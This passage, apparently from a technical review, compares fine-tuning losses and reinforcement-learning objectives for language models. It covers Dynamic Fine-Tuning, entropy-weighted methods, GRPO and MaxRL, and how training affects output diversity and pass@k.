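| Measure on FinQA (%) | a = 0, clean | a = 0, 20% wrong | a = 0.25, clean | a = 0.25, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 21.9 | 15.6 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 33.5 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| Pass@16 | 58.7 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 61.3 |

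The wrong answers lowered the score by six or seven points with the log-likelihood loss and by less than one point with the mildly sharpening loss. Three of the four settings were run only once, but repeated runs of the fourth varied by about half a point, which is small compared with the gap between the losses. The test could not include the linear loss because its score never moved away from zero.

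This robustness likely comes from how fast the model learns each answer. Once the model has learned something from the clean questions, a random wrong answer is usually less likely than a right one, so the gate reduces its influence. The ideal solution can't explain the robustness, because with one training answer per question it is the same for both losses, even when that answer is wrong.

### The same gradient from reinforcement learning

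Developers usually adapt a trained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example answers. Most of its token probabilities are already well above zero by then, so the slow start matters less. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which has the same gradient as the linear loss but is derived from reinforcement learning.

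Reinforcement learning averages the reward times the gradient of the log-probability over the model's own outputs. If the model produces the training answer with probability p, and the reward is 1 for that exact answer and 0 otherwise, this average is p times the gradient of log p, which equals the gradient of p. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the gradient of log p, which is larger by a factor of 1/p. Wu and colleagues regard this factor as a distorted reward that makes updates too large for unlikely answers, and they cancel it by multiplying the log-likelihood loss by p.

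Training has to treat the multiplier as a constant. Otherwise, the loss would be −p log p, which falls as p decreases below 0.37, so training would make unlikely correct tokens even less likely. Wu and colleagues also apply the multiplier to each token separately, because multipliers for whole answers can be numerically unstable. Together, these two choices give the linear loss on single tokens.

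Their objection to the factor 1/p is weaker than it looks, because the factor cancels against the p in the softmax slope when the gradient is taken with respect to the logit. The log-likelihood loss therefore gives a gradient of magnitude 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Unlikely tokens still get the largest gradients, and whether those are too large depends on whether the tokens are worth learning.

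Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens helped considerably in mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the public NuminaMath-CoT collection and tested them on five sets of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score was 21.3% before fine-tuning, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The other four models also gained more from Dynamic Fine-Tuning, though the weakest, LLaMA-3.2-3B, scored only 4.7% with it, compared with 3.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

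### Where the linear loss helps and where it fails

Li and colleagues reproduced the result in mathematics, then looked for tasks where it would not hold. They fine-tuned base models, which have no earlier fine-tuning, on three kinds of data: 67,000 solutions from the same mathematics collection, 23,000 medical questions with reasoning, and 40,000 synthetic puzzles based on letters drawn with text characters. They compared the log-likelihood and linear losses on single tokens, with one pass through the data. Before training, they measured each model's average probability for the tokens in the training answers.

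| Task and model | Average probability before training | Score before training (%) | Log-likelihood (%) | Linear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

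Training with the linear loss made performance on the puzzles worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, a measure of how closely the answers resembled the correct strings fell from 45 to 10, while log-likelihood training raised it to 82. As the exponent a increased, accuracy in mathematics rose until a was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10, but on the puzzles the best value was 0.1, the lowest that Li and colleagues tried.

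Two further experiments suggest that the benefit in mathematics comes from ignoring unlikely tokens. When Li and colleagues kept the log-likelihood loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2%, slightly higher than with the linear loss. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on only the most likely 10% of tokens gave the best results.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the gain in mathematics. Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at temperature 1, as Wu and colleagues had, but used temperature 0 for medicine and the puzzles. A long solution sampled at temperature 1 has many chances to go wrong on an unlikely token, so a sharper model has an advantage even if it has learned no more mathematics. In the translation experiment by Wiher and colleagues, switching from plain sampling to greedy search more than doubled the score with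 no change in training. A fair test would also sample the log-likelihood model at a lower temperature.

### Prior knowledge and noisy data

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well prepared a model already is for the task. In mathematics, a well-prepared model gives most training tokens a high probability, so a token with a very low probability is often a mistake or an arbitrary choice of wording. In an unfamiliar task, the model gives nearly every correct token a low probability, so a loss that ignores such tokens leaves it almost nothing to learn from.

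They support this account with a theorem about which loss reduces the model's error faster at the very start of training. For a well-prepared model, they assume that the probabilities of the true next token and the training token add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. They checked this in the four mathematics models, where between 73% and 81% of training tokens had a probability above 0.55 before fine-tuning. This supports the assumption on average, but the theorem requires it to hold in every context. For an unprepared model, they assume that all tokens are equally probable, which is less realistic because even the puzzle tokens had average probabilities hundreds of times higher than this assumption implies.

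The proof for well-prepared models also assumes that enough of the training tokens are wrong. If they are all correct, both losses change the model in the same direction and the log-likelihood loss changes it more, so it reduces the error faster however much the model already knows. Training on a wrong token usually takes probability away from the right one, and only then is the other loss's smaller change an advantage.

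An experiment by Li and colleagues on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, shows how much label noise matters. Qwen2.5-14B answered 82% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, so its prior knowledge was strong. Even so, with clean labels the log-likelihood loss did better than the linear loss, at 95.0% against 93.4%. After they altered some of the labels, the log-likelihood loss scored 27.0% and the linear loss 91.6%. They class the model as weak on the clean version of the task and strong on the noisy version, but the model and the questions are the same in both. The fall to 27.0% is surprising, because they describe the noise as small and a model that merely reproduced the noisy labels would still rank the right answer first.

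Results in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are further evidence that prior knowledge is not the whole explanation. The paper tested Dynamic Fine-Tuning on instruction-tuned models, using 19,000 mathematics solutions with correct answers written by a much larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 43.8% to 66.5%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to only 55.3%. Dynamic Fine-Tuning also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the other two models, and it lowered the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 68.3% to 63.5%. These models already knew a good deal of mathematics, so if prior knowledge were the whole explanation, Dynamic Fine-Tuning should have done better than ordinary fine-tuning. A plausible reason it did not is that the unlikely tokens in checked solutions contain methods worth learning. However,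 the models, data and tests all differ from those in the earlier studies, so the comparison is not controlled.

Prior knowledge probably still matters. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the linear loss's advantage grew steadily as model size increased from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. In seven languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Nepali, log-likelihood training worked better for both models they tried. On general instructions, judges preferred the linear-loss model in 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters and 57.5% at 14 billion, but this result is less convincing because they also cut the learning rate by a factor of 50 between the two sizes.

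### Exponents and weights that adapt

If the best exponent depends on what the model already knows, one option is to choose it separately for each token. Wang and colleagues do this in Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT). At each position, they set the exponent a to the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, which is the chance that two random draws from the model would give the same token. This sum is near 0 when the model is uncertain and near 1 when it is confident.

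Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. If the model gives the other 0.99 to one other token, the exponent a is 0.98 and the gate is 0.011, so the correct token has little influence. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred tokens, a is 0.01 and the gate is 0.95, almost the same as for the log-likelihood loss. The linear loss gives a gate of 0.01 in both cases. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with DEFT, the average exponent rose from 0.65 to about 0.95 in mathematics, and from about 0.05 to 0.45 on the puzzles.

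DEFT also has a feedback loop, because a sharper prediction raises the exponent and a higher exponent sharpens the prediction. In the running example, training can settle at the power distribution with s = 2, whose squared probabilities add up to exactly 0.5, or with all the probability on A. The sharpness of the final model may therefore depend on how sharp it was at the start.

Diao and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood loss at each position by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They want to prevent fine-tuning from damaging a model's other abilities, and they blame this damage on "confident conflicts", where the model is nearly certain of one token and the training text has another. When they skipped the tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, most of the damage disappeared. They explain that confident conflicts produce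 very large gradients, but in the two cases above, the gradient with respect to the logits is only about 1.4 times as long for the confident model as for the uncertain one. The harm may come more from what the update overwrites than from its size.

The entropy weight is the same for every possible next token at a position. If training treats it as a constant, it cancels out and the data distribution still minimizes the loss. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning therefore changes what the model learns first without making a sharper distribution optimal. Wang and colleagues compared this method with DEFT and the two fixed losses.

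| Task and model (scores in %) | Log-likelihood | Linear | Entropy-adaptive | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.5 | 35.8 | 23.4 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 32.1 | 15.8 | 30.4 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 41.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 39.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0 | 47.7 | 43.0 |

DEFT came close to the linear loss or beat it in mathematics, and it avoided the linear loss's failure on the puzzles. Entropy weighting didn't improve the mathematics results, which fits the idea that the gains there come from sharpening or from ignoring unlikely tokens. On the same kind of puzzle, Li and colleagues got 35.2% from log-likelihood training of the same model, while Wang and colleagues got 0.8%. This gap suggests that details of the training setup matter a great deal, and DEFT's advantage over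 log-likelihood on the puzzles could be much smaller under other settings. The linear loss scored zero in both studies.

Entropy weighting did better at its intended purpose of preserving general ability. After the mathematics training described above, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 3.2 points on tests of general ability with ordinary fine-tuning, 4.1 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 1.1 with entropy weighting. The model trained with entropy weighting still scored 65.5% in mathematics.

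However, high entropy is an imperfect sign that a token is worth learning. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, point out that a filler word such as "umm" tends to appear where many continuations are possible, so entropy weighting emphasises it. When they inserted noise into training text, entropy weighting ranked 55% of the noise tokens among the most important 10% of all tokens. Their method, which compares the correct token's rank in the model's predictions with the rank expected from the model's uncertainty, reduced this to 26%.

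Low entropy can also be misleading, because a model can be confident and wrong. Diao and colleagues advise against using their method to correct outdated facts, where training is meant to override what the model has already learned.

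## Reinforcement learning as a reshaped likelihood of being correct

All the losses so far need a written answer for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Let P be the total probability that the model gives to all the correct answers to a question. P is also the average reward on that question, so the obvious aim is to maximise it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms maximise the average of h(P) over the training questions, where h is an increasing function that differs between algorithms. The function h plays the same role for P as the score function f does for the probability of a single output.

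### What each algorithm maximises

REINFORCE (1992) samples answers and follows the gradient of the log-probability of each correct one. On average, each correct answer contributes the gradient of its probability to the update, as it does with the linear loss. These contributions sum to the gradient of P, the total probability of the correct answers, so h(P) = P.

Rejection sampling keeps drawing until it has a fixed number of correct answers, then averages their gradients. The average update is the gradient of P, divided by P, which is the gradient of log P. The more common version fixes the number of draws and skips a question if none of its answers is correct, so h is only close to log P.

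Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard algorithm for reasoning models, draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction does not change the average update. If a correct answer has probability P and earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0, the standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)). Dividing the gradient of P by this standard deviation gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √P. This result is exact only in the limit of large groups.

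One can also train directly for pass@k by setting h(P) = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. In every case, the slope of h weights each question's gradient.

| Objective | Weight h′(P) | P = 0.01 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(P(1 − P)) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Log P | 1/P | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Pass@8 | 8(1 − P)⁷ | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |

The log objective gives a question that the model solves 10% of the time nine times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. REINFORCE and GRPO weight the two equally, though GRPO gives both more weight than a question the model solves 50% of the time. Pass@8 gives almost no weight to the easier question, because the model nearly always solves it within eight attempts.

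For small P, 2 arcsin √P is approximately 2√P, which, apart from a constant, is the score function of the sharpening loss with a = 0.5. So on hard questions, GRPO lies between the linear loss and the log-likelihood loss. On easy questions it resembles neither, because its weight grows again as P approaches 1.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain P. A model flexible enough to solve every question maximises all of these objectives by making P equal to 1 for each one. A convex f made the ideal solution one-hot because the outputs in the data competed for probability, but h applies to the total probability of the correct answers, so its shape creates no competition between them. The shape of h does affect which questions the model learns first and, if it cannot solve them all, which ones it leaves unsolved.

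### Maximum likelihood from sampled answers

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the choice of h matters a great deal in practice and that log P is the right one. Their method, MaxRL, starts from a series for the logarithm:

log P = −Σ (1 − P)ᵏ / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since (1 − P)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, the gradient of log P is the sum, over all k ≥ 1, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. REINFORCE uses only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

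Suppose the model makes N attempts at a question and K of them are correct. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update when K is zero. Given at least one success, the average update is the gradient of log P. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, so the weight on the gradient of P is

[1 − (1 − P)ᴺ] / P

which is what the first N terms of the series give. With 16 attempts, the weights for P = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9 are 14.9, 8.1 and 1.1. More attempts bring the objective closer to log P, whereas in REINFORCE they only make the estimate less noisy. Davis and Recht derive the same function, up to a constant, for rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws. Tajwar and colleagues add a correction that reduces noise, and in code their algorithm differs from GRPO mainly in dividing by the average reward instead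 of the standard deviation.

They first tested it on image classification, where the exact log-likelihood loss is available for comparison. The model sampled a label and received a reward if the label was correct. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary log-likelihood training, while REINFORCE made almost no progress. The escape times in Lin and Ie's analysis predict this. With a thousand classes, P starts near 0.001, and climbing from there takes a time of order 1,000 for the linear loss and 7 for the logarithmic loss.

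The next test used a million different mazes and a model with three million parameters. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, where RLOO is a less noisy variant of REINFORCE. With 16 attempts, MaxRL also beat GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes through the questions. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell far below that of the starting model. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30 passes.

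The final experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets and raised pass@k above the base model's in seven of eight comparisons. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to get the same result. These models are small by current standards, but the advantage appeared in every setting and has a clear explanation in the weights.

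### The ideal solution keeps the odds between correct answers

The function h determines how much each question counts. A separate issue is how training divides probability among several correct answers to one question, such as different proofs of a theorem.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. Let p₀ be its distribution, r(y) the reward for answer y, and β the strength of the penalty. The usual objective is to maximise

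Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the base model. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(y) must equal the same constant λ:

r(y) − β log [p(y) / p₀(y)] − β = λ

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat p₀ as a prior belief that the reward updates.

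A base model might give a question's two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. With β = 0.5, the ideal solution changes these to 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. It multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1 for every β. If the reward were the base model's own log-probability, the solution would be a power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β. But a checker's reward is the same for all correct answers, so the ideal solution lowers the probability of wrong answers without sharpening the distribution over the correct ones.

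GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, nevertheless argue that the usual settings specify a target with a single mode. If rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty exaggerates the difference, and the ideal solution does collapse. With β = 0.001, for example, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If rewards are equal, a correct answer that was rare in the base model stays rare relative to the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a solution multimodal only when all its high-reward answers have high probability, but the imbalance comes from the base model and the objective doesn't make it worse.

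Their remedy changes the target by adding β log [p₀(z)/p₀(y)] to a fixed reward for each answer y above a reward threshold, where z is the most probable of these answers under the base model. This term cancels p₀(y) in the solution, so all answers above the threshold end up equally probable. They report that this improves quality and diversity in both language models and models that generate molecules.

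### Why the odds change during training

With rewards of 0 and 1, any narrowing among correct answers must therefore come from something other than the ideal solution. Many training runs drop the KL penalty. Without it, every distribution with P = 1 is optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single correct answer, and the path of training determines which one the model reaches.

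That path favours likely answers even if the gradient is exact. If each answer has its own logit, the slope of P with respect to the logit of a correct answer with probability p is p(1 − P). In the example, the likelier answer's logit therefore rises three times as fast as the other's at first. Following the slope in small steps gives the probabilities in the right-hand column.

| P | Correct answers if the odds stay at 3 to 1 | Correct answers under gradient training |
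|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (start) | 0.300 and 0.100 | 0.300 and 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 and 0.175 | 0.575 and 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 and 0.225 | 0.800 and 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.743 and 0.248 | 0.950 and 0.040 |

The odds are 8 to 1 when P reaches 0.9 and 24 to 1 when it reaches 0.99. Although the rarer answer is correct, it gains a little probability at first and then ends with less than it started with. Replacing P with h(P) multiplies both slopes by h′(P), which changes the speed but not the path. On a single question, REINFORCE, GRPO and the log objective would therefore all narrow the distribution by the same amount at the same accuracy. A real network does not have a separate logit for each answer, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

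*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes collapse to expected-reward training rather than insufficient exploration. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

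The same mechanism operates on single tokens. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the change in entropy after one small step as approximately

−η × Cov(log p, p × A)

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage, meaning how much better than average a token turned out. Entropy falls when likely tokens earn above-average rewards. It can rise when the rewarded answers are unlikely ones, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out. A model that already knows something about a task will mostly be in the former situation.

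He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested for this bias in a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. For the first 800 theorems, they compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. The likelier a proof was before training, the more often its probability rose, and the rarest correct proofs almost never became more likely. The paper calls this rank bias and tentatively attributes it to the optimiser, because the GRPO loss itself does not favour likely proofs. The logit calculation suggests that ordinary gradient steps are enough to produce much of this bias.

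Giving likely correct proofs up to 25% less reward than unlikely ones reduced GRPO's bias toward proofs that were already likely. Taking several gradient steps on each batch also helped. GRPO stops raising a proof's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one reaches a set limit, so after the likely correct proofs reach it, further steps raise the probability of the unlikely ones.

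This limit, called clipping, can also reduce variety. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost freely. A matching lower limit stops the algorithm from reducing the probability of penalised tokens too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper one lowers it. The effect of clipping on variety therefore seems to depend on the other settings, including the number of steps per batch.

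### Noise that adds up

Random error in the updates can narrow a distribution even when the average update is zero. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every answer, so its distribution should not change on average. But suppose that two answers start with a probability of 0.5 each, and a random step moves one to 0.6 and the other to 0.4. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats whichever answer gains. The next step starts from the new distribution, so later updates have no tendency to restore the original probabilities.

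Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at each step, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates. This condition need not hold everywhere in a neural network. More surprisingly, they predict that a reward of −1 for every answer should also reduce entropy in the long run, although it penalises likely answers most often, and their experiments confirmed this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that reduce gradient noise slowed the loss of entropy, though the models reached similar rewards.

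*CoRPO* (2025) describes an earlier result that fits this account. Training that only penalises wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while training that only reinforces correct ones reduced diversity. Rewards of 0 and −1 give the same average gradient as rewards of 1 and 0, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the average gradient. The difference could therefore come from noise. Reinforcing only the correct answers that happen to appear in a sample randomly changes the odds between correct answers, while penalising wrong answers mostly adds noise elsewhere.

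Huang and colleagues protect variety directly by applying the KL penalty only to the distribution over correct answers, so the model can still move probability away from wrong ones. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this method gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety. With no penalty, the model did best on problems similar to its training set but collapsed on much harder ones.

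### The dispute over translation

Researchers debated the same effect in machine translation before reasoning models existed. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proposed that reinforcement learning improved translation models by making their distributions "peakier", regardless of what the reward measured. They simulated a single REINFORCE step from 10,000 starting distributions, giving every token the same reward. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, as the accumulated-noise account would predict. In a real translation system trained with a BLEU-based reward, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while the score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

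They also doubted that training could promote good but unlikely tokens. In their simulations, the best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In about half the cases where a real model ranked another token first, the best token ranked fourth or lower.

The strongest evidence for their explanation was that a constant reward improved BLEU about as much as a meaningful one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer could not reproduce this result in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They trained one model on text like its original data and adapted another to a new domain.

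| Training (BLEU, beam of five) | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Plain policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| With average reward subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training compares several sampled translations of each sentence. In the new domain, the constant reward raised the average probability of the most likely token more than any other reinforcement learning method did, but the translations did not improve. A more peaked distribution alone therefore cannot explain the gains in that domain. Subtracting the average reward, which lets the model learn from bad translations as well as good ones, also moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

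Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that Choshen and colleagues saw little benefit from meaningful rewards because their model was learning from data it had already trained on. When the possible gain is only about half a BLEU point, a sharper distribution can have as large an effect as the reward. Despite this disagreement, peakiness increased in both studies.

### Entropy and accuracy

In reasoning models the loss of entropy is larger and faster. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to the relation between test performance R and average token entropy H:

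R = −a e^H + b

In this formula, a and b are constants fitted to each model, and a is unrelated to the loss exponent. The curve implies a performance ceiling of b − a, reached when entropy is zero. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the study covered eleven open models from four families, trained without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models achieved 76% of their eventual performance gain.

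Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for performance. But the two would move in opposite directions even if training left the variety of correct answers untouched. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

H = H_b(P) + P × H⁺ + (1 − P) × H⁻

H⁺ is the entropy among correct answers, H⁻ is the entropy among wrong ones, and H_b(P) is the entropy of whether an answer is correct, which is never more than 0.69 nats. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so raising P lowers total entropy. In the three-answer example, moving all the probability to the two correct answers while keeping their ratio at 3 to 1 cuts total entropy from 0.90 to 0.56 nats, but H⁺ stays at 0.56. Total entropy is therefore a poor measure of lost variety, and H⁺ is a better one.

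The ceiling also depends on the training method. Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance described above. *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, reports that this improved average scores over GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that one such method slowed collapse but did not always prevent it. In some of its runs, low entropy accompanied useful sharpening, and in another, entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell.

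### Does training add new abilities?

If training only moves probability towards answers that the base model already gives, the base model should catch up with the trained model when it gets enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models had higher pass@1 on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but that the base models often overtook them in pass@k as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

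Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including GRPO, and found that the choice made little difference. In each case, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k was still lower than the base model's at large k. Lost entropy can therefore explain only part of the decline.

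Pass@k depends only on P, so this crossover does not show narrowing among correct answers, although many accounts treat it as evidence of that. A model that always gives the same correct proof has a pass@k of 1. The crossover requires P to fall on some questions. Suppose a base model solves one question with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.48, while pass@128 falls from 0.96 to 0.56. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of questions the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

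Narrowing could still contribute indirectly if a method that training suppresses on one question is the only one that works on another. How much weight training gives each question may also matter. Tajwar and colleagues found that GRPO and RLOO pushed success rates towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them more spread out. They suspect that the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy questions partly explains this.

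In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts k up to 1,024.

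Guessing probably inflates some base models' scores in mathematics, but it cannot explain all the results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models could solve. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test. The crossover also appears in Lean, where the checker accepts only complete proofs. The GRPO model that He and colleagues tested there did better than the base model with up to 16 attempts and worse with several hundred.

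The crossover is not inevitable, however. He and colleagues note that raising pass@k at large k requires progress on questions with P near 1/k. Increasing P by a fifth from 1/512 raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%, while the same increase from 1/8 barely changes it. Their changes to GRPO, which included a stronger KL penalty and the extra reward for unlikely proofs, improved pass@k over a wide range of k. During one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, the base model proved 7,707, standard GRPO 7,860 and the best modified version 8,065. MaxRL also improved on the pass@k of its base models at large k.

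*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Higher pass@k at a few hundred attempts does not prove that an ability is new, since the base model might succeed with a few thousand. The difference between a new ability and a rare one matters less in practice as the base model's probability of success, P, gets smaller. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, training that raises this to once in a hundred makes it practical to find a solution by sampling.

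## Sharpening whole outputs and sharpening single tokens

Raising next-token probabilities to a power can have the opposite effect to raising whole-output probabilities to the same power. This difference also applies to the training losses. With a loss exponent of a = 0.5, the ideal solution squares the next-token probabilities if the loss scores single tokens, and squares the output probabilities if it scores whole outputs.

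### A two-token example

Suppose every output has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4 (these are tokens, not the translations in the running example). Four equally likely tokens can follow A, so each output that begins with A has probability 0.15. After B, one token has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1, so the outputs that begin with B have probabilities 0.36 and 0.04. The most likely output therefore begins with B, although A is the more likely first token.

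| | Original | Token probabilities squared | Output probabilities squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token is A | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.407 |
| First token is B | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.593 |
| Each output beginning with A | 0.150 | 0.173 | 0.102 |
| Likelier output beginning with B | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.586 |
| Other output beginning with B | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Squaring the token probabilities makes A more likely, while squaring the output probabilities makes it less likely. Token-level sharpening even lowers the probability of the most likely output. With s = 4, that probability falls to 0.16, whereas sequence-level sharpening raises it to 0.89.

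### The look-ahead factor

Under the power distribution, the weight of a first token v is the sum of the powers of all the outputs that begin with v. Each of these outputs has probability p(v) × p(c | v), where c is the continuation, so the sum is

p(v)^s × Σ p(c | v)^s

The first part is v's weight at temperature 1/s. The second part, the look-ahead factor, depends only on what might follow v. It is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for B. Squaring the token probabilities gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of A. Multiplying by 0.25/0.82 reduces these to 0.69 to 1, which gives A the probability of 0.41 shown in the table.

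The same formula holds at every position, given the text so far. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. Nothing follows the last token, so the factor there is 1 and the two kinds of sharpening agree.

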